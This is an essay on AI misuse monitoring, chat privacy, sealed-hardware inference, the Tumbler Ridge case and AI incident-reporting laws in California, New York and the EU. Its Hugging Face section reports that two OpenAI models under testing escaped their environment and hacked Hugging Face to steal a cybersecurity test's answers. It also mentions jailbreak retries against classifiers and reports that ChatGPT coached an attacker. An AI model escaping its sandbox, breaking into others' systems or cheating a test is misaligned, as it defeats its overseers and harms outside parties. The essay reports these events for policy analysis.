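Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to the provider, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Sealed-hardware services are designed to make the decrypted text available only to the model. Apple introduced one, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

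These services run on chips that encrypt their memory so that even the people who run the data centre can't read it. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. Before sending anything, the user's device checks that the signed fingerprint matches a published version of the software. This process is called remote attestation. The device then encrypts the request so that only the machine it has checked can decrypt it. The model answers inside the protected memory, the machine encrypts the reply, and the software erases the request.

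Some abuse detection survives, since the provider can place a classifier inside the sealed area along with the model.

| Check | Does it still work? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses a request | Yes |
| A classifier blocks an answer | Yes, inside the sealed area |
| The provider looks at payments and traffic volume | Yes, unless the service also hides who the user is |
| Software compares conversations over weeks | Only if the sealed system keeps an encrypted history |
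| Staff read a flagged conversation | Only if the user shares it |
| Investigators search old prompts for a new clue | No, unless someone designed the system to allow it |

A sealed classifier can also send a short alert. If an alert contains one of ten categories and one of four severity levels, there are 40 possible alerts, so each reveals a little over five bits of information. That is enough to suspend an account but far too little to reconstruct a conversation.

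Whoever writes the classifier chooses what it reports. A provider, or a government with power over it, could add a category for people who criticise a particular minister, and the classifier would report them without exposing their text. Users are protected from this only if outsiders can inspect each version of the classifier before it runs. But publishing the classifier also makes it easier for attackers to study, and fast updates against new jailbreaks leave little time for inspection.

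Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. He lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. If a sealed classifier bans a toxicologist by mistake, no employee can read the conversation and spot the error, so to appeal, the toxicologist has to hand over the text the system was meant to protect.

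Sealed hardware makes it much harder and riskier for a company to read conversations secretly, but it doesn't make it impossible. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail showed that a person with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several makers' protected chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The provider has that access because it owns the servers, so users still have to trust whoever controls physical access to them.

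### Courts and police

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had already deleted. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change whether it trained models on their conversations, but it could no longer keep its usual promise to delete such chats within 30 days.

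A district judge upheld the order in June. With some exceptions, OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs after September 26, 2025, but it kept the logs it had already set aside. In November, Wang ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district court upheld that decision in January 2026.

The order didn't cover API customers with zero data retention, who had no stored data to preserve. For other users, a deletion period is a company's normal practice, which a judge can suspend for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Removing names also gives limited protection, because people often describe themselves in enough detail that a reader who knows them would recognise them.

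Police demands are usually narrower. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first known US warrant for information about the person who entered particular ChatGPT prompts. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts, and agents asked OpenAI for data on the user. OpenAI supplied the data, although the agents had apparently identified their suspect by other means.

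This search began with a known suspect. Police could also use the same technique to start from a topic, for example by demanding the name of everyone who had asked about a certain drug or protest. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argued in December 2025 that chatbot companies should fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying, and regularly publish how many demands they receive. OpenAI, which does publish counts, received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts. That is a small number for a service of its size, but the data is now two years old.

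### The Tumbler Ridge account

A provider can also go to the police without being asked. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24 (2026) reported that the conversations raised concerns about possible violence, and that staff considered contacting the police but decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

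In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not referred the account (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning, which was the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user could count as an imminent risk without ever mentioning a target, a method or a time. She wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria.

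The software had detected the account and a person had reviewed it, so the failure was in the decision about disclosure. Longer storage or more scanning would have made little difference to that decision. Better detection might have helped with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public, even though it had a system for spotting banned users who return.

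Many Canadians concluded that the law should require such referrals. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government needed to know which conversations police were "blind to", according to paNOW. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thought a law was possible but wanted any duty to be narrow, warning that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). Violent fantasies, crime fiction and angry jokes are common and attacks are rare, so a low threshold for reporting would send police to many harmless people, some of them in a mental health crisis.

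People also disagreed about which law should cover chatbots. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* urged the government to bring consumer chatbots into its planned online-harms law immediately. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objected to using that law for chatbots. The underlying problem, according to The Logic, is that conversations with a chatbot are much more intimate than the social media posts that earlier versions of the law mainly addressed.

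The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. The bill would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026) and require them to submit safety plans to a new commission (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026). But it contained no duty to report violent content to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for one and criticised its absence the day after the bill was introduced (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

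The dispute widened in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. If that is right, the conversations are evidence about the model's behaviour as well as the user's. Sharma asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026)).

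Authorities have also struggled to obtain the records. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that by October 30, more than eight months after the attack, OpenAI was challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting. The dispute concerned how the company had handled one user's conversations. OpenAI may have sound legal reasons for the challenge, and it had already given the police information about both accounts.

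### Does safety require monitoring?

The case for monitoring depends on four premises:

1. Some people use AI models to prepare serious harm.
2. Some of this misuse is visible early enough only in their conversations.
3. To recognise it, someone has to store conversations and compare them over time and across accounts.
4. The harm this prevents outweighs the harm to everyone else's privacy.
5. So providers should store and monitor conversations.

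The threat reports strongly support the first premise. The second is harder to defend because outsiders discovered several of the best-known cases. WhatsApp noticed the Cambodian scammers, and Gambit found the attacker in Mexico. But in both cases the crimes were already under way, and OpenAI could learn what the scammers had been doing only because it still had their conversations. Organisations that appeared only in GTG-20006's plans had nothing to find on their own systems. The second premise holds for a minority of cases, including some serious ones.

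Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave Axios an example that supports the third premise. A user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question is normal for a security professional, but together they may suggest an attack. Anthropic also describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. A classifier can't detect this pattern if it keeps no record of earlier attempts.

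These examples show that someone must keep the conversations for a while, but they don't show that it must be the provider. The newer schemes from OpenAI and Anthropic were designed so that conversations can be kept without the provider holding them, which weakens any claim that safety requires employees to have access to everyone's text. So far, these schemes have been available only to businesses, which have security staff and their own cloud accounts. Consumers generally have neither, so a similar scheme for them would probably have to use sealed hardware.

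Civil-liberties groups mostly attack the fourth premise. They object, among other things, that a company that stores conversations to catch hackers will sooner or later receive a court order about something else, as OpenAI did. Companies can reply that they delete most conversations after a month, which limits what a later order can cover, but the New York Times case shows that a court can order them to stop deleting.

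Another objection is that people who expect surveillance stop asking legitimate questions. Some evidence for this comes from outside AI. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had dropped after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may likewise stop talking to a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. Nobody knows how often that happens, because providers have no record of conversations that never took place.

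Critics can also argue that determined offenders will move to models they run themselves, leaving providers to monitor mainly innocent people. This is a good reason not to expect too much of monitoring, but a weaker reason to stop it, because many offenders are careless and the most capable models are still available only through companies.

The premises support automated scanning fairly well, and also short storage with a freeze on deletion after a credible flag. They give much less support to long storage by default, or to police referrals on weak suspicion. Companies could help determine the right storage period by publishing, for each serious case, the age of the oldest conversation their investigators needed. If most cases required only the last ten days of conversations, keeping them for 30 days would be hard to defend. If investigators regularly ran out of evidence at day 30, Anthropic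 would have a much stronger argument for the rule its customers disliked.

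## Duties to report incidents to public authorities

No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, so what the police learned depended on the company's own reporting threshold. California and the European Union now require AI companies to report some events to public authorities, and New York will do so from January 2027. Most known misuse probably falls below these laws' reporting thresholds.

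### What counts as an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused such harm but didn't. An incident is serious if its harm exceeds a threshold set by a law or an authority.

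A misuse case is a single instance of misuse, whether or not it causes harm. The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 used Claude to help steal a drone-parts maker's emails, which was both a misuse case and an incident. For an organisation the group had only discussed as a target, the group's activity was at most a near miss.

The threshold can matter more than any other part of a reporting law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider finds 1,000 misuse cases in a year. A law that covers any case that harms someone might require 300 reports, one that covers only damage above $1 million might require 20, and one that covers only catastrophes might require none.

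| What the law requires the provider to report | Reports in the invented year |
|---|---|
| Every misuse case | 1,000 |
| Cases that harmed someone | 300 |
| Cases with more than $1 million in damage | 20 |
| Catastrophes only | 0 |

An authority that receives no reports under the last rule can't tell whether the provider found 1,000 cases or none.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law encourages them to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition.

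Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", and the law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

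A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

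This last condition excludes a lot of misuse, because it isn't met when a criminal supervises the model closely. Under the other requirements, a developer whose frontier model's weights were stolen would have no duty to report the theft unless it led to death or injury, even though the thieves could run the model on their own computers, where the developer couldn't see how they used it. A provider that caught someone preparing a biological weapon and stopped them before any harm occurred would apparently have no duty to report it either.

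The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The law doesn't require the developer to report prompts, indicators or the number of accounts involved.

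A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty but face no fine.

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. The first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). There appears to be no public count yet of incidents received under SB 53.

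Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A victim or a security company could therefore tell the state about an event that the developer had missed or concealed. However, Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### The Hugging Face break-in

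The best-known test of SB 53 so far was a July 2026 incident that did not involve misuse. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the company that distributes open models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that state reporting laws arguably didn't apply, and that they would have required very little information if they had.

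SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required reports of some events that increased the risk of a catastrophe without causing one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted the earlier version, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026).

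OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the requested changes would make the law cover models still in training or evaluation, as well as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

That change would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, but it would do little about misuse, because criminals and spies mostly use models that companies have already released. If the state applied the same test to released models, it would hear about many of the break-ins in Anthropic's threat reports.

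### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act into line with California's law and gave New York's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce rules.

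The main difference is the deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The gap may be smaller in practice, depending on when each period starts. Before the final amendments, Berman and Oberfield (2025) wrote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours would start when the company determined that an incident had occurred.

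Suppose a company investigated for ten days, as Anthropic did with the Chinese espionage campaign, and decided only at the end that a reportable incident had occurred. Its New York report would be due on day 13. Its California report would be due on day 15 if the company counted as having discovered the incident on the first day.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the final act has lower fines than the original proposal and omits the proposal's whistleblower protections. Hochul's office put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

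### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amended act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU even if they are based elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

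- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is a much lower threshold than California's. A single death can be enough, and there is no minimum sum for damage to property.

The duty for general-purpose models is more relevant to misuse. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce it a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

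A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The company then sends updates until the matter is resolved. Signatories are also expected to look for incidents in outside sources such as media reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

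The code describes serious cybersecurity breaches as including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. It isn't clear whether "cyberattacks" means attacks on the provider, attacks carried out with its model, or both. The wider reading would cover state hacking campaigns, while a reading limited to attacks on the provider would leave out most of them unless they also caused one of the harms in the act.

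The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems is unlikely to reveal much misuse. The reports go to national authorities, and an ordinary chatbot or programming agent isn't a high-risk system just because a criminal uses it. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes a regulation, in force since July 27, that set fixed delays for many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to Forkast, the main group of these rules moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June. Incident reports are unlikely to be common before December 2027, whenever the reporting duty formally starts.

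Companies may also be unsure what to report. The European Commission issued draft guidance on high-risk incidents in September 2025 (A&O Shearman, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*), but it still listed the guidance as in preparation when it later proposed the delays.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
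| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Much the same as California's | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Cal OES | The state; the Department of Financial Services enforces the law | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
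| What the public gets | Anonymised annual totals | Annual report by the new state office | No duty to publish the reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement a year later |

### Three events under each definition

The first event is the Chinese espionage campaign GTG-1002, treated as if it had happened in 2027. The group broke into a handful of organisations before Anthropic stopped it. Nobody is known to have died, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage, so neither California nor New York would require a report.

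Even far greater damage might not trigger a duty to report, because people reviewed Claude's results between stages, sometimes for only two to ten minutes. Lawyers could argue about whether these reviews are "meaningful" oversight. In the EU, whether the incident must be reported depends on how the AI Office reads the code's category for cybersecurity breaches, and on whether data theft counts as a breach of fundamental-rights law.

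In a hypothetical scam, a network uses a chatbot to write to victims in several languages, and 5,000 people lose an average of $20,000 each. The total is $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. To pass the threshold at the same average loss, the network would have to rob more than 50,000 people. The state would also have to treat all the thefts as a single incident, and the model would have to commit them without meaningful supervision. Under EU law, the losses could well count as serious harm to property. But a provider may see only translation requests, and it often doesn't know how much the victims lost. OpenAI couldn't verify the losses in the Cambodian case.

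In the third event, also invented, criminals run a downloaded model on their own server and use it to break into a group of hospitals. The hospitals cancel operations for a week, and several patients suffer serious harm. This could be a serious incident under the EU's definition, but the model's developer never learns of it and so can't report it. SB 53's reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers an incident.

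| Event | California and New York | EU (general-purpose models) | OECD definition (no duty to report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage on a hosted model, stopped by the provider | No | Possibly | Incident |
| $100 million scam with AI-written messages | No | Possibly, if the provider learns of the losses | Incident |
| Hospital attack with a self-hosted model | No | No, unless the developer hears of it | Incident, if anyone finds out that AI was involved |

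Authorities would not reliably learn about any of the three through AI reporting laws. The laws would also not cover most attacks that a provider stopped before they caused harm, although these are the cases that providers can describe best. Nothing in Guru and colleagues' study suggests that any of its 832 banned accounts would have met California's threshold.

The hospitals would probably have to report the attack under other laws. EU cybersecurity rules require many essential organisations to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, and data protection law has its own 72-hour deadline. Authorities would therefore learn about the attack, but they might not learn that AI was involved.

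### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outside or government evaluators test advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to incident reporting. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which would have set national standards for incident reports, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The sponsors referred to "serious safety incidents", so the bill's effect on misuse would depend on whether that phrase covered crimes by users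 or mainly model failures.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors first outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others.

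Tests before release can show how a model could help a criminal, but not how criminals later use it. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule concerns unintended actions by models, so it may not cover a person's deliberate fraud. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Hashim and colleagues. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would not apply until mid-2028.

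Another House bill, introduced in June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)). A company could comply fully by reporting that its model can write advanced malware, without mentioning anyone who had used it for that.

A federal law could also reduce the information California receives. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's, even if the federal reports never go to the state. Companies would not have to file the same report twice, but California would depend on the federal government to share the reports.

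### A common form and the aviation model

In 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The framework creates no duty to report, and countries can adopt it without changing their laws. If several authorities used it, researchers could combine their reports, which they can't do with the AI companies' threat reports. But countries' totals would still not be comparable if they set different thresholds for reporting, for example if one collected every serious fraud and another only catastrophes.

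In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. Pilots have less reason to fear NASA than their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, because NASA doesn't punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. The system has received more than two million reports.

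An AI version could collect accounts that companies would be reluctant to publish. For example, a provider might report that it missed a fraud network for four months because its classifier handled one language badly, or that an employee wrongly dismissed a flag. The proposed SAFE exchange could gather such reports.

The comparison is limited because pilots mostly report their own honest mistakes, while misuse involves someone who means to cause harm. NASA's system gives no protection for crimes or accidents, and separate laws require airlines to report accidents. Crashes are also hard to hide, whereas only the provider and the offender may know about an AI-assisted fraud.

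Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier AI developers. A reader could often guess which company had filed a report about a popular programming agent, for example. An AI incident reporting system on this model would have to combine several similar events or wait a long time before publishing. It would probably work best for near misses and failures of detection, alongside a legal duty to report serious harm.

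### Objections to reporting duties

Too many reports could overwhelm an authority. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, and a rule requiring a report on each would be useless. The 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study average about 16 a week, which a small team could review. A sensible law could require immediate reports of serious harm and quarterly summaries of the operations that a provider's staff investigated. The summaries would also give the authority the totals missing from the companies' threat reports.

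A harder problem is that a duty to report the incidents a company discovers can discourage it from looking for them. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). OpenAI had disclosed the event itself, so other companies may conclude that openness is risky. The case is weaker evidence of that risk than it first appears, because Hugging Face had already detected the break-in and OpenAI could not have counted on secrecy.

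Lawmakers could bar authorities from using a report against the company that filed it, if the company reported promptly and honestly, while still allowing lawsuits based on other evidence. They could also require a minimum level of monitoring, so that a company could not avoid the duty to report by failing to look for incidents. The EU's requirement to keep track of serious incidents is a step toward such a minimum.

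Authorities also need some way to check that companies report what they find. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower protections help, but an employee has to know about an incident and be willing to come forward.

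Outsiders can sometimes check a company's published promises. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its safety framework required. The Midas Project could compare the framework with what OpenAI had said about the model. Outsiders could not make a similar comparison if a company never filed a confidential incident report.

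Voluntary reporting has been limited. Rishi Bommasani, part of a Stanford group that tracks AI companies' transparency, said that only three of the 13 companies the group had studied regularly made incident reports (CalMatters, 2025). That finding supports a legal duty to report, but a duty with California's threshold would change little for the other ten.

Companies have reason to worry that their reports will leak. A detailed report might explain how an attacker got past a classifier, and attackers also target public authorities. The European Commission, whose AI Office receives the EU's reports, had personal data stolen in October. This is a good reason to leave working jailbreaks and full conversations out of a first report, but a count of cases and a general description of the harm would be of little use to an attacker.

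Public bodies, like companies, can withhold information. The Commission took four weeks to confirm the October attack, and SB 53 bars Cal OES from including in its annual report anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets. Reporting incidents to an authority may therefore improve government decisions without telling the public much. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Laws could also require authorities to publish how many reports they received, what kinds of harm these described and how many they investigated.

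Providers can't report evidence they don't have, even under a perfectly enforced duty. The best remedy is probably to add questions about AI to the reports that victims already have to file, such as whether investigators found prompts, calls to a model or other traces of AI use. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 operations, providers found 120 and incident responders recognised 100, including 12 that providers also found. A duty on providers alone would reveal at most 120 operations. Adding the responders' cases would raise the total to 208, including 40 that used self-hosted models.

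## Access for researchers, auditors and governments

Through a reporting duty, an authority learns only what the law or its forms cover. Cal OES, for example, must ask for four pieces of information about a critical safety incident, and the number of fraud networks a company found that year isn't among them. With public-interest access, people outside a company, such as academics, auditors or officials, can choose their own questions about its records and have some way to check the answers. They don't necessarily read any conversations.

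Outsiders might ask whether AI-assisted fraud rose this year or a provider just got better at finding it. Suppose a provider has a million accounts in each of two years, and bans 200 for fraud in the first year and 400 in the second. The table lists forms of access from least to most intrusive.

| Form of access | Misuse questions it can answer | What it can't answer | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
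| Standard public statistics | How many accounts the company banned, and why | Whether misuse or detection changed | Very low |
| Released aggregate datasets | Which uses are common, and where | How much rare misuse there is | Low, if the company leaves out small groups |
| Conversations donated by users | How people word requests and how models respond | How common misuse is, since offenders rarely donate | Moderate; people mentioned in a chat haven't consented |
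| Queries the company runs for outsiders | Whether an unchanged classifier finds more than last year | Whether the company ran the query properly | Low |
| Vetted researchers in a secure environment | Roughly how much misuse the company missed | Anything the company didn't store | High for the people in the sample |
| Auditors or government staff inside the company | Whether the counts and samples are genuine | What offenders did on other services | Highest, if officials can look up individuals |

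Even full access to every provider's logs would leave out people who run open-weight models themselves.

### Published numbers

If fraud bans rose from 200 to 400, standard statistics would show the increase but not its cause. They would be more useful if companies published them monthly, along with the dates of major changes to their detection systems. If most of the increase came in the two weeks after a company introduced a new classifier, better detection would be a more likely explanation than an increase in fraud.

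Aggregate datasets show what people use a model for, but they can hide misuse. Since February 2025, Anthropic has released tables from its Economic Index, which uses the Clio grouping method to match conversations with a US government list of job tasks that does not include fraud. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort messages by topic and found that more than 70% of consumer use was unrelated to paid work. It would have counted a scam letter as writing. The study also excluded users who had opted out of model training, and a cautious fraudster can opt out too.

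Companies often protect privacy in such datasets by removing rare entries, but this can also hide rare misuse, as with Clio. A similar dispute has already arisen in the EU over search engine data. In July 2026, the European Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web. According to PPC Land, Google wanted to remove about 90% of unique queries from the data, but the Commission did not allow it.

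The Commission moved from a rule based on how often people entered a query toward rules based on the query's length and the names or other entities in it. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes this as an improvement but identifies remaining weaknesses. MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’* reports that Google objected to "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". Anyone who released chatbot data would also have to choose between these types of rule.

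### Donated conversations

WildChat is the best-known public collection of chatbot conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built it by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. It contains a million conversations, and automated tools rated about 10% of the users' messages as toxic. Researchers can search it for scam scripts without OpenAI's permission.

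The share of scam requests in WildChat is a poor guide to their share in ChatGPT as a whole, though. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide, while the prospect of publication probably put off careful criminals. A later release could contain twice as many scam requests simply because different people took part.

Users also can't consent on behalf of other people whose details appear in their chats. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found that personal details often appeared in WildChat when people asked for translations. Someone who pastes in a letter may reveal its author's private information as well as their own.

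Data donation may work better with victims. *Beyond access* (To, Hook and Galabo, 2026) describes the Smart Data Donation Service at the University of York, which is designed to let people give their digital data to researchers safely. Fraud victims could donate the messages scammers sent them. Researchers could then compare the messages from year to year, but would often have to guess whether AI had written them.

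### Queries that the company runs

A company can also run an analysis for outsiders and give them only the result. In the invented example, outsiders could ask the company to keep the first year's classifier and run it on the second year's conversations. If the old classifier again leads to 200 bans under the same rules, the new classifier probably explains most of the increase, but if it leads to 400, fraud probably rose.

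But fraudsters may have learned to avoid the old classifier, so its count could stay flat while fraud grew. Running the new classifier on the first year's conversations would be a useful second test, but a provider that deletes API logs after 30 days no longer has most of them. Outsiders therefore need to arrange the comparison in advance.

OpenAI's usage study included a small precedent for this kind of access. The researchers used a secure system to match people's jobs with their ChatGPT activity, and it gave results only for groups of at least 100 users. A similar system could return fraud counts without showing anyone a conversation.

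Outsiders would still have to trust the company to run the query correctly. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. A researcher had noticed that the data did not match a separate report Facebook had published. If the company had released only one set of numbers, the error could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What happened to social-media research

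Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying Facebook and Instagram, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou was the lead author of a UK taskforce's report on access to social media data. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

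Access can also get worse without ending. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) complain that X charges high fees and that TikTok's research API is incomplete and buggy.

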